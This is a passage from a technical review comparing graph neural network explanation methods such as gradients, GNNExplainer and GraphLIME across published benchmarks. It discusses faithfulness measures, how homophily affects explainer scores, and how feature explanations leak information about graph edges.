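Agarwal and colleagues derive similar bounds for stability and fairness. The stability bound for GraphMask, for example, limits the change in its mask to a constant times the change in the representations at the two ends of an edge. For fairness, they measure the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model gives them a positive prediction, and how much this gap changes when the model has only the explanation. The change is at most the sum of the errors that the explanation introduces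 in each group. In the experiments, unfaithful explanations also tended to distort the gap, with a correlation of 0.87.

The table shows the unfaithfulness measured on five of the graphs, where lower is better. Recidivism links defendants with similar records, Credit defaulter links people with similar payment behaviour, and ogbn-arxiv is a citation graph of 169,343 papers.

| Method | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter | Cora | ogbn-arxiv |
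|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.208 | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| Grad | 0.185 | 0.233 | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.528 |
| IG | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.147 | 0.002 | 0.528 |
| GraphLIME | 0.158 | 0.191 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.260 |
| Random edges | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.338 |
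| GraphMask | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.586 |

Grad and IG are close to random features, and GNNExplainer is almost identical to random edges. On these graphs, the kind of mask mattered more than the explainer that produced it. (GNNExplainer outputs both kinds of mask, and one figure in the study groups it with the feature explainers, so its match with random edges may be partly a coincidence.)

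Agarwal and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are weak on faithfulness and that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets. Their tables support the first conclusion for feature masks. But random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness only on Recidivism and MUTAG, although they also had the lowest average across all the datasets.

The success of random edges may be due more to the graphs than to the explainers. A customer in the German credit graph has more than 20 neighbours on average, all with similar applications. If the model averages their features, as GraphSAGE commonly does, a random quarter of them gives nearly the same average as the full set. GraphSAGE also processes the customer's own features separately, which an edge mask doesn't affect. Almost any edge mask would then look sufficient. A necessity test would have helped show whether any edges mattered.

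GraphLIME had a lower error than Grad, IG and random features on all eight node-classification graphs. These results are the best independent evidence for GraphLIME, especially on ogbn-arxiv, where its error was half that of random features. On Cora, the gap between 0.001 and 0.002 is too small to mean much. All eight results come from GraphSAGE models, whose separate weights for a node's own features may favour GraphLIME.

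### Opposite results within one benchmark

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand et al., 2022) compared nine explainers on four GNN architectures: GCN, GAT, GIN and APPNP, which makes a prediction at each node and then spreads it through the graph. GNNExplainer was much better or much worse than gradients, depending on the test.

The node classification comparison used RDT-Fidelity, the noise-based measure. On a GCN trained on Cora, Zorro scored 0.97, PGM-Explainer 0.84, GNNExplainer 0.71, IG 0.45 and Grad 0.15. An empty explanation also scored 0.15. Grad and Grad × Input scored within 0.02 of the empty explanation on all three citation graphs and all four backbones.

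This result probably reflects the scale of the gradient scores. Taken literally, it would mean that the gradients carry almost no information about the model, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.94 that Grad × Input later achieved in Nerini and colleagues' test. RDT-Fidelity treats a soft mask as a set of fractions, so if a word has a gradient of 0.01, the test keeps 1% of its value and replaces the rest with noise. Multiplying every score by 50 would leave the ranking unchanged but could greatly improve the result. GNNExplainer avoids this problem because its mask is learned as a set of fractions, and pertinence avoids it by using only the order of the scores.

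Rathee and colleagues also ran a test that does use rankings, and gradients did better in it on Cora. They took nodes that a model had misclassified and linked each to 10 training nodes with its correct label. They retrained the model, selected the nodes it now classified correctly, and checked how many of the 10 added neighbours appeared in the explainer's top 20. The table shows the average share of added neighbours in the top 20 for three of the explainers.

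| Explainer | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Grad | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| IG | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The computation graphs had roughly 100 nodes, so a random top 20 would contain about a fifth of the planted neighbours. Grad did better than that on Cora but worse for the GCN on CiteSeer. GNNExplainer's results are impressive, but the test lacks an important control, a baseline that ranks direct neighbours first without using the model. This baseline would usually find all 10 planted nodes, because they are all direct neighbours of the explained node and a typical Cora paper has only about four others.

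On graph classification, gradients looked much better under RDT-Fidelity. For the GCN on PROTEINS, which sorts proteins into enzymes and non-enzymes, Grad scored 0.93 and GNNExplainer 0.38. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer scored higher than Grad, with 0.73 against 0.39 for the GCN and 0.96 against 0.86 for the GAT.

The high scores on PROTEINS are weak evidence that gradients were faithful. All six gradient-type methods scored exactly 0.93 with the GCN, although they compute different things. The graphs have only three features per node, and the models' accuracies were between 58% and 69%. A model that gives most graphs the same class will keep its prediction under nearly any mask. Rathee and colleagues included an empty explanation only for node classification, so PROTEINS has no baseline that could rule this out.

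The final reversal was on Movie Reviews, a set of 2,000 reviews turned into graphs. Each word is a node, and edges link words that occur within a window of three. The task is to classify reviews as positive or negative. Because the features are word embeddings, which people can't interpret, the researchers kept them intact and removed nodes. They averaged Fid- and Fid+ over five explanation sizes from 1% to 50%.

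| Backbone | Fid-: Grad | Fid-: GNNExplainer | Fid+: Grad | Fid+: GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| GAT | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| APPNP | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

GNNExplainer was the worst method on Fid- with every backbone except GIN, where it matched Grad. Rathee and colleagues suggest that the test was unfair to it. GNNExplainer learns its feature and edge masks together, but the test used only the edge mask, after converting edge scores to node scores as Funke and colleagues did. That conversion favours words with many links, whether or not any single link matters. The conversion can't fully explain the poor results, though, because it did no visible harm with GIN.

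### Strong results for saliency

GraphFramEx, by Amara and colleagues, is the main older study in favour of gradients. It compared twelve methods on ten real node-classification graphs, mostly with GCNs. Grad (listed as Saliency) had the best combined score for necessity and sufficiency when explanations had 10 edges. In the setting that tests faithfulness most directly, with hard masks and the model's own prediction as the reference, Occlusion did slightly better than Grad but took about 10,000 times as long.

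Grad's advantage was in necessity. Most methods found sufficient explanations, but only Grad, Occlusion and a baseline called Distance reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in at least one setting. Distance ranks edges by how close they are to the explained node, without using the model. Its success points to a weakness in the test. Ten edges are often enough to include every citation of a Cora paper, so deleting them cuts the paper off from the graph. An explainer can therefore get a high Fid+ without identifying which citations mattered.

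Saliency in this study also differs from the edge gradient in He and Mishne's theory, because Amara and colleagues computed gradients for node features, turned them into node scores, and gave each edge the average score of its two end nodes. Half of the overall ranking comes from settings that use the true label rather than the model's prediction as the reference. The study is therefore good evidence that a simple gradient is a strong baseline, but only indirect evidence about edge gradients.

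On standard synthetic graphs with planted motifs, the ranking was nearly reversed. PageRank, another baseline that ignores the model, matched the motifs best, and Grad was among the worst. All nodes in those graphs have the same features, so feature gradients provide little information.

GNNExplainer performed best on a graph of eBay transactions, where the task was to explain frauds that the model had correctly detected. The graph links 207,749 transactions to the accounts, addresses and payment tokens they used. Amara and colleagues think GNNExplainer did well because it scores edges and features separately, which helps when the two provide different evidence. This is plausible, but results from one graph and one type of model aren't enough to confirm it.

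Results for gradients were also mixed in the 2023 GraphXAI benchmark. SubgraphX had the lowest unfaithfulness and Grad the second-lowest. On feature masks, however, Grad was only 0.001 better than random.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table shows the results for the three explainers that researchers in this area treat as representative of their families. Higher is better for pertinence and RDT-Fidelity, and lower is better for unfaithfulness and Fid-. The unfaithfulness scores are averages over the eight node-classification graphs.

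| Study | Task | Measure | Grad | GNNExplainer | GraphLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerini and colleagues | Node classification, GCN and GAT | Pertinence, features | 0.61 | 0.90 | Not tested |
| Nerini and colleagues | Node classification, GCN and GAT | Pertinence, edges | 0.68 | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Node classification, GraphSAGE | Unfaithfulness (random features 0.14, random edges 0.07) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
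| Rathee and colleagues | Node classification, Cora, GCN | RDT-Fidelity (empty explanation 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.71 | Not tested |
| Rathee and colleagues | Graph classification, PROTEINS, GCN | RDT-Fidelity | 0.93 | 0.38 | Not tested |
| Rathee and colleagues | Graph classification, Movie Reviews, GCN | Fid- | 0.02 | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Amara and colleagues | Node classification, ten graphs, mostly GCN | Mean of necessity and sufficiency | First of 12 | Behind Grad | Not tested |
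| Amara and colleagues | Node classification, eBay frauds, GCN | Mean of necessity and sufficiency | Behind GNNExplainer | First | Not tested |
| GraphXAI | Node classification, synthetic graphs | Unfaithfulness | Second of eight | Behind Grad | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement disappears when feature masks and edge masks are considered separately. Plain Grad was weak on features in all four studies that scored them. One reason may be that the gradient can be large for words absent from a paper, which are most words, even though keeping or replacing a zero often changes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes those words from the top of the ranking, which is consistent with the rise from 0.61 to 0.94 in Nerini and colleagues' test. In edge or node explanations, gradients usually matched or beat GNNExplainer. The main exceptions are the planted neighbours and the eBay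 graph.

The results also depend on how a study converts between node and edge masks. *BAGEL* splits edge scores between nodes, while *GraphFramEx* averages node scores to score edges. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* gives each node the average score of its edges, and discards masks whose highest and lowest scores differ by less than 0.001. An explainer that often produces such flat masks is therefore judged only on its remaining masks.

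Converting a soft mask to a hard one can make an explanation even worse. In the test with planted neighbours, 42% of the nodes in GNNExplainer's top 20 were planted, for a GCN on Cora. When Rathee and colleagues used the same scores but kept every node that scored above average, the explanation grew to 108 nodes, nearly the whole computation graph, and the planted share fell to 11%.

Results also depend on what replaces the missing input. On Cora, Agarwal and colleagues set a random three-quarters of a node's features to zero and changed the predicted probabilities by only 0.002. Rathee and colleagues replaced all the features in the neighbourhood with noise and changed the GCN's predicted class 85% of the time. The tests also differ in scope and underlying GNN, but they show how an explainer can look nearly perfect in one study and useless in another. When zeroing random features has almost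 no effect, the test cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

The GNN's architecture can change how explainers rank even when the dataset and measure stay the same, as the results for GIN on Movie Reviews show. On Cora, Amara and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations were sufficient mainly for GATs, while IG did much better with GINs. Necessity scores varied less. Most early comparisons used a single architecture, which is why *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* tests twelve explainers on eight architectures. But it evaluates explanations only of correct predictions, and Amara and colleagues found that most explainers do worse on incorrect ones, which are often the predictions a user most wants to understand.

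The 2026 comparison supports two findings from the 2022 studies. Simple gradient methods are hard to beat at ranking edges, provided the scores keep their signs, and no explainer is best on every measure. The claim that gradients are generally unfaithful has not held up, because it came mostly from tests of unmultiplied feature gradients or of raw gradients used as soft masks. Only one of these studies tested GraphLIME, so there is still too little evidence to rank it.

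## Explanations on homophilic and heterophilic graphs

Most of the comparisons above average over graphs, which hides any effect of homophily. Agarwal and colleagues tested for such an effect in the GraphXAI benchmark and reported that explanations were 55.98% more faithful on a homophilic graph than on a heterophilic one. The explainers, the models or the test could be responsible for this gap.

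### Averaging like and unlike neighbours

Consider a one-layer model that averages a node's value with those of its three neighbours and multiplies the result by a single weight:

$$z = w\,\frac{x_v + x_1 + x_2 + x_3}{4}$$

As in a GCN, the node's own value passes through the same weight as its neighbours' values. In the homophilic case, all four values are $+1$ and $w = 1$, so $z = 1$. In the heterophilic case, the node's value is $+1$, its neighbours' values are $-1$, and $w = -1$, so $z = 0.5$. In this second case, the neighbours' values support the prediction, but the node's own value lowers $z$.

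GraphSAGE avoids this conflict by giving the node a separate weight. In the heterophilic case, a model of this kind could compute

$$z = 0.5\,x_v - 0.5\,\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3} = 1$$

so that both terms support the prediction. The table shows the logit after structural deletion, with the average recomputed over the nodes that remain. With no neighbours left, the separate-weight model takes their average to be 0.

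| Neighbours kept | Homophilic, shared weight | Heterophilic, shared weight | Heterophilic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the homophilic case, every set of edges is sufficient, even a random one, and none is necessary. In the heterophilic case with a shared weight, keeping one neighbour leaves the prediction undecided, and removing all three reverses it. The three neighbours are identical, so no explainer could choose a better one. The fidelity scores differ between the two graphs even though every explainer does exactly as well as chance on both.

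With separate weights, any single neighbour is again sufficient, although the graph is just as heterophilic. The difference comes from the cancellation between the node and its neighbours, which depends on the model as well as the graph. This is only an illustration, since trained GNNs have many features and several layers, but Zhu and colleagues blamed the same cancellation for GCN's low accuracy on heterophilic graphs.

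Unlike deletion, message suppression keeps the denominator at 4, so keeping only one neighbour lowers the logit from 1 to 0.5 in the homophilic case and from 0.5 to 0 in the heterophilic one. GEF, GraphXAI's unfaithfulness score, is 0.026 for the homophilic case and 0.030 for the heterophilic one, compared with 0 and 0.030 under deletion. The measured gap between homophilic and heterophilic graphs can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on how the tester removes edges.

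The next table shows the output of three explainers. Here, GNNExplainer masks messages, applies a small size penalty and leaves the node's own value unmasked.

| Explainer | Scored part | Homophilic, shared weight | Heterophilic, shared weight | Heterophilic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | Node itself | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grad | Each neighbour | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.167 |
| Grad × Input | Node itself | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
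| Grad × Input | Each neighbour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| GNNExplainer | Each edge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle case, only Grad × Input shows that the node's own value opposes the prediction. Grad gives the node and its neighbours the same score, although they have opposite effects. GNNExplainer returns the same edge mask in all three cases and has no edge to represent the node's own value.

A version of GNNExplainer that recomputes the average would distinguish the two shared-weight cases. It would keep all three edges in the heterophilic case. In the homophilic case, changing an edge's weight doesn't affect the logit, so the size penalty would remove every edge.

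### GraphXAI's controlled comparison

The two graphs in GraphXAI's test come from ShapeGGen, the generator that labels each node by the number of house motifs near it. A parameter $\eta$ controls homophily, with $\eta = 1$ for the homophilic graph and $\eta = -1$ for the heterophilic one. The generator first builds the edges, assigns the labels and draws the features. It then adjusts the features to minimise

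$$L(X) = \eta\,\big(-\bar s_{\text{linked, same class}} + \bar s_{\text{linked, different class}} + \bar s_{\text{unlinked, different class}}\big)$$

where each $\bar s$ is the average similarity between the features of two nodes, taken over a sample of such pairs. (The published algorithm uses a symbol that stands for a distance elsewhere in the paper, but the signs produce homophily only if it means a similarity.) With $\eta = 1$, linked nodes of the same class become more alike, and nodes of different classes become less alike. With $\eta = -1$, the reverse happens.

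This procedure does not change any edges or labels. Both graphs have 13,150 nodes, split into classes of 4,382 and 8,768, and 46,472 edges. Their homophily ratio $h$ may therefore be identical. The experiment varies whether linked nodes have similar features, not whether they share a class, so its result does not transfer directly to graphs such as Cora and Chameleon.

Agarwal and colleagues compared Grad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, IG, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer. Their experiments use three-layer GIN and GCN models, but they do not specify which one produced the homophily result. They show the scores for that comparison as bars in a chart, without exact values. For the homophilic graph alone, they do tabulate the unfaithfulness of node masks, where lower is better:

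| Method | GIN | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.579 | 0.638 |
| Grad | 0.392 | 0.498 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.452 | 0.620 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.557 | 0.653 |
| IG | 0.545 | 0.672 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.632 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.541 | 0.622 |
| PGExplainer | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| SubgraphX | 0.254 | 0.344 |

Even on the homophilic graph, most explainers did little better than choosing nodes at random. With the GCN, only Grad and SubgraphX did clearly better, and guided backpropagation and IG did worse. So the conclusion that explainers "perform well" on homophilic graphs is too generous for this dataset.

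The 55.98% is also hard to convert into scores. On the homophilic graph, the eight explainers average 0.479 with the GIN and 0.585 with the GCN. If the homophilic average were 55.98% lower than the heterophilic one, the heterophilic average would be 1.09 or 1.33, above GEF's maximum of 1. The percentage may instead be relative to the homophilic score, which would put the heterophilic average at 0.75 or 0.91. It may also come from a different run, because the paper's comparison of motif sizes gives an average of 0.7476 for nominally the same homophilic graph. The chart clearly shows the direction of the result, but its size is uncertain.

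Three further checks bear on what caused the gap:

- **Model accuracy.** The paper does not report how accurate the models were on either graph. A GNN that struggled with the heterophilic graph could have relied on different evidence or been less stable when parts of the input were missing.
- **Feature signal.** Both graphs start with four informative features out of 11 and the same separation between classes. However, the adjustment changes the seven features that were supposed to be noise. With $\eta = 1$, it pulls classes apart on those features, which can make them useful for predicting the label. With $\eta = -1$, it makes the classes look more alike.
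- **Random controls.** The chart shows the eight explainers without a random one. If random nodes also became less faithful on the heterophilic graph, as random edges do in the small model under deletion, part of the gap has nothing to do with the explainers.

In a separate GraphXAI experiment, varying the share of informative features from 4 in 21 to 8 in 11 changed the faithfulness of feature masks only slightly. This suggests that a modest difference in feature signal would not produce a 56% gap, although the experiment did not cover node masks.

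A gap measured on node masks may not hold for edge masks. On the homophilic graph, SubgraphX had the lowest unfaithfulness for node masks but the highest for edge masks, at 0.548 compared with 0.419 for random edges. PGExplainer had the lowest for edge masks, at 0.171. The experiment also does not show whether the gap would shrink with GraphSAGE, which, unlike the GCN and the GIN, has separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours.

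### BetaExplainer

Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024) proposed *BetaExplainer* partly in response to GraphXAI's results. Like GNNExplainer, it searches for an edge mask that preserves the model's output, but it learns a probability distribution for each edge's weight instead of a single number. A wide distribution means that the edge's importance is uncertain. The user chooses a beta prior, which can favour weights near 0 and 1, and the method updates it by comparing the model's outputs on the masked and full graphs.

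BetaExplainer was tested with two-layer GCNs on five ShapeGGen graphs, one of them heterophilic, using ten random seeds per test. On the heterophilic graph, it was significantly more faithful than GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, though the faithfulness scores appear only in a chart. Its advantage over GNNExplainer at finding the planted motifs was not significant on that graph. BetaExplainer took 15.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 for GNNExplainer and 0.5 for SubgraphX.

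The settings make GNNExplainer a weak baseline. Sloneker and colleagues trained its masks for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. If they used Adam, as PyTorch Geometric's implementation does, each mask parameter could move by only about 0.002 in total, and the edge weight it controls by about 0.0005. The final ranking would then depend heavily on the random starting values. They report choosing the settings that gave the best results, but if those settings barely change the mask, they don't test the method well.

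BetaExplainer had other advantages. It minimises the KL divergence between the two outputs, which is what GEF measures. Sloneker and colleagues also tuned its prior separately for each dataset, using scores that require knowing the planted motifs. For the ShapeGGen graphs, the evaluation focused on the best-performing subgraph. The experiment shows that, with those settings, a learned mask can preserve a GCN's predictions on this heterophilic graph better than two existing explainers, but it doesn't show that heterophily made them do worse.

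### Results on real graphs

GraphFramEx includes six real graphs that researchers commonly use as heterophilic benchmarks: Chameleon and Squirrel (Wikipedia articles), Actor (actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page), and Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin (university web pages from the WebKB collection). Amara and colleagues mostly average explainer scores over datasets, but they report the GCN's accuracy on each one. The numbers of neighbours below are approximate and based on their node and edge counts.

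| Dataset | Nodes | Neighbours per node | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 4 | 80.3% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 3 | 67.6% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 4 | 77.9% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 32 | 63.2% |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 83 | 37.6% |
| Actor | 7,600 | 9 | 28.6% |
| Cornell | 183 | 3 | 53.2% |
| Texas | 183 | 3 | 51.1% |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 4 | 53.5% |

A difference in explainer scores between Cora and Actor could come from the GCN's accuracy rather than from heterophily. The GCN was wrong about 20% of the time on Cora and 71% on Actor, and explainers in the same study generally scored lower on wrong predictions.

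A weak model can also make explanations look better. On Texas, the GCN's accuracy was 51.1% but its F1 score was only 0.285, which suggests it did badly on the smaller classes. If it assigns most pages to the same class regardless of their links, almost any explanation will preserve its predictions.

Using the same explanation size for both graphs is also a problem, because Fid+ will tend to be higher on the sparser one. Deleting ten edges can cut a typical Cora paper off from the graph, but it removes only about an eighth of a typical Squirrel article's links.

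Heterophily does not clearly favour one type of explainer in the rankings. Saliency had the best combined score overall, but Occlusion did better on Wisconsin, Actor and Facebook when the aim was to explain the model. Wisconsin and Actor are heterophilic benchmarks, but Facebook is the graph on which the GCN was most accurate, at 92.6%. Occlusion had no such advantage on Chameleon, Squirrel, Cornell or Texas.

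More recently, *COMBINEX* (2025) looked for small changes to features and edges that alter a GCN's prediction. On Wisconsin, one of the WebKB graphs, it always found such a change. The version that changed only features needed to alter about 0.1% of them, and the reported edge change was 0.000 for the versions that could also change edges. EGO, a baseline that changes edges, succeeded in only 1.9% of cases. This GCN's predictions were evidently easy to change through features. An explainer that scores only edges could miss this sensitivity to features, although EGO's low success rate may also reflect a poor search.

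Global explainers, which describe how a model recognises a whole class rather than explaining one prediction, have been tested on Amazon-ratings and Minesweeper. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) selects nodes that represent many others in the GNN's internal representations. A language model then writes rules about each selected node's features and neighbourhood, and revises the rules where they do not match the GNN's predictions. Fidelity here is the share of test nodes on which the rules match the GNN's prediction, so higher is better.

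| Labelled homophilic | Fidelity | Labelled heterophilic | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (text version) | 0.83 | Amazon-ratings | 0.82 |
| CiteSeer | 0.92 | Minesweeper | 0.86 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | Questions | 0.92 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | BA-Shapes | 0.93 |

These scores are no worse on heterophilic graphs. GCNeuron, an older global explainer, scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on the graphs it could handle, which included both kinds. The comparison is rough because Questions belongs in the right-hand column only if one corrects $h$ for class size. Rules that summarise a neighbourhood may also avoid problems that affect scores for single edges. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that GNNs on heterophilic graphs are inherently hard to explain.

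Questions also provides an example of a faithful explanation that looks wrong. Its inactive users mostly link to active ones, yet the rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours were also inactive. Armgaan and colleagues examined the model's predictions and found that it had classified the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. The GNN had learned a homophilic pattern that the data did not contain, so the rule described the model correctly, even though anyone judging it by the true labels would have rejected it.

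### What an average homophily ratio hides

A graph with $h = 0.5$ could consist of nodes that each have equal numbers of like and unlike neighbours. It could also consist of one region where every edge joins like nodes and another, with just as many edges, where none does. An explainer might do very differently in the two regions, and an average over the graph would conceal it. The homophily of a single node avoids this problem:

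$$h_v = \frac{\text{number of neighbours of } v \text{ in the same class as } v}{\text{number of neighbours of } v}$$

Accuracy varies with $h_v$ even within one graph. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) tested six GNNs on five datasets and found that homophilic nodes tended to be easier to classify, even where they were rare. Retraining only the final part of a model, sometimes just its last linear layer, often recovered the information needed to classify heterophilic nodes correctly. The original model's representations therefore often contained useful evidence that its final part did not use properly. A faithful explanation of the original output should reflect this failure instead of highlighting the evidence the model ought to have used.

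Two graphs with the same low $h$ can pose very different problems for a model and its explainer, depending on how nodes of different classes connect. Neighbours from another class can still be highly informative, as in the dating network described earlier. Gong and colleagues describe work that separates such benign heterophily from malignant cases, in which standard GNNs do badly.

In heterophilic graphs, useful evidence can also be further from the node being classified. In the dating network, a man's two-hop neighbours are other men, and several GNNs for heterophilic graphs use two-hop neighbours for this reason. As shown earlier, scores for single edges handle two-edge paths badly, so explanations could get worse because the evidence is further away, not because linked nodes differ in class.

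*Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (2026) offers another possible mechanism. In its experiments, GNN performance dropped sharply as graphs were made more heterophilic by repeatedly giving nodes labels unlike those of their neighbours. The paper attributes the drop to subgraph patterns that are easy to learn but do not cause the correct label. These patterns helped a GCN on homophilic graphs but misled it on heterophilic ones. A faithful explainer would highlight them in both cases, but its explanations would look worse on the heterophilic graphs when compared with the true cause.

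The WebKB graphs are too small to support firm conclusions. GraphFramEx tests on 20% of the nodes, which is about 37 nodes in Cornell and Texas and 50 in Wisconsin. With 37 nodes, one changed prediction moves a class-based fidelity score by 2.7 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. Gong and colleagues note that one class in Texas has a single node. Some of the models in He and Mishne's experiments on these graphs also learned little.

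### A fairer comparison

Comparing nodes within one trained model would avoid many of these problems, because the architecture, weights and training data stay the same. A tester could group nodes by $h_v$, keep only correct predictions, and match the groups on number of neighbours and the model's confidence. The two nodes in the small model, for example, would not have been matched, because their original logits were 1 and 0.5.

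The groups should be based on predicted classes as well as true ones. On Questions, inactive users had few inactive neighbours by true class but many by predicted class. Funke and colleagues calculate homophily both ways, counting only the nodes that Zorro selects. Their measure can show whether a model relies on neighbours that it places in the same class. Because it depends on the explainer, however, it should not define the groups in a test of that explainer.

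Each explanation also needs a random control of the same size. If $U$ is an unfaithfulness score, the useful quantity is

$$\text{gain over random} = U_{\text{random}} - U_{\text{explainer}}$$

On GraphXAI's homophilic graph with the GIN, the gain is 0.325 for SubgraphX, 0.187 for Grad and 0.045 for GNNExplainer. Comparing these with the gains on the heterophilic graph would show whether the explainers themselves got worse. The gain can be large only if random explanations score poorly, so the tester should also report $U_{\text{random}}$ and a necessity score. In the homophilic example, random edges are already perfectly sufficient, so no explainer can improve on them.

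Synthetic graphs are still useful for testing cause and effect if they change the right property. One test could vary the share of edges within a class while keeping each class's features and the number of neighbours fixed, and another could vary label informativeness separately. If the models differ in accuracy, training the better one for fewer steps could equalise it, although a half-trained model may rely on different evidence. A useful second check is to compare only nodes that both models classify correctly.

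Finally, the same test should use both a GCN and a GraphSAGE model, each under structural deletion and message suppression. A gap that appears only for the GCN under deletion would suggest that the cancellation in the averaging example is responsible. If explainers lose their advantage over random explanations in all four combinations, that would greatly strengthen the case that heterophily makes the explainers themselves less faithful.

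## Whether feature explanations reflect the graph's edges

GraphLIME and plain gradients score only features, but their explanations can still carry information about edges. In a citation graph, if linked papers get similar explanations and unlinked papers do not, someone who compares the explanations learns something about which papers cite each other. Most measurements of this effect come from privacy research, where the edges may be friendships or medical contacts. They are also relevant to faithfulness, because a GNN computes its predictions from both the edges and the features.

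### Label-fidelity and edge-fidelity

Sahoo and colleagues define two quantities that are easy to confuse. Label-fidelity is the share of nodes that the model still classifies correctly when it has only the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores:

$$\gamma_L = \Pr_v\big[\hat y_v^{\,\text{top-}k} = y_v\big]$$

Edge-fidelity compares the explanations $\phi$ of different nodes. For a random edge $(i,j)$ and a random node $u$ that is not linked to $i$, it is the probability that the linked pair has the more similar explanations:

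$$\gamma_E = \Pr\big[\cos(\phi_i,\phi_j) > \cos(\phi_i,\phi_u)\big]$$

Label-fidelity and edge-fidelity can each be high while the other is low. Suppose every edge in a dating network joins a man and a woman, a model predicts each person's gender from their own "man" or "woman" feature, and the explainer selects that feature. Label-fidelity is then 1. But the explanations for two linked people always have a similarity of 0, so no linked pair has more similar explanations than an unlinked pair, and edge-fidelity is 0.

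An explainer can also have high edge-fidelity but low label-fidelity. Suppose the papers come from closed research groups whose members all cite each other, and each group has a rare word that occurs in all its papers and nowhere else. An explainer that selects only this word has an edge-fidelity of 1. If the model ignores the word and predicts the topic from other words, label-fidelity with $k=1$ is no better than guessing.

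Explanations that contain no information about edges have an edge-fidelity of 0.5, or less if there are many ties. An edge-fidelity of 0 can still be informative, as in the dating network, where dissimilar explanations are a strong hint that two people may be linked.

Both quantities are imperfect measures of faithfulness. Label-fidelity, as written, compares the prediction with the node's label instead of the model's original prediction. If a model is right 60% of the time, an explanation that keeps the whole input scores 0.60, and one that happens to correct the model's mistakes scores higher. Edge-fidelity can be high even for a model that doesn't use the edges, because papers that cite each other share words and Grad × Input gives nonzero scores only to words a paper contains.

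### Explanations without added noise

Olatunji, Funke and colleagues explained two-layer GCNs and measured how well the similarity of two nodes' explanations separates linked pairs from unlinked ones. Their AUROC is close to edge-fidelity, except that the linked and unlinked pairs being compared need not share a node, and ties count as half. Their baseline used the similarity of the nodes' raw features instead. CoraML is another citation graph, with 300 dense text features, and Bitcoin is the network of traders used to test PGM-Explainer. Zorro-S is a soft-mask version of Zorro.

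| Compared | Cora | CoraML | Bitcoin | CiteSeer | PubMed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Grad | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Grad × Input | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Zorro | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| Zorro-S | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GraphLIME | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
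| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Gradients carried the most information about edges on every graph. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer were near chance on Cora, CoraML and Bitcoin. Even combined with the nodes' features and labels, these explanations reached an AUROC of at most 0.76 on Cora, below that of raw features alone. But on Credit, a graph of borrowers with only 13 features, both explainers did better than raw features.

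The same study measured the explanations' faithfulness with RDT-Fidelity, the noise-based measure, and their sparsity with entropy. Higher RDT-Fidelity means a more faithful explanation, and lower entropy means a sparser one.

| Explainer | Fidelity: Cora | Fidelity: CoraML | Fidelity: Bitcoin | Entropy: Cora | Entropy: CoraML | Entropy: Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 3.99 | 5.24 | 0.64 |
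| Grad × Input | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 3.99 | 5.30 | 0.64 |
| Zorro | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.83 | 3.33 | 0.37 |
| Zorro-S | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 2.49 | 2.75 | 0.96 |
| GraphLIME | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 7.27 | 5.70 | 2.05 |

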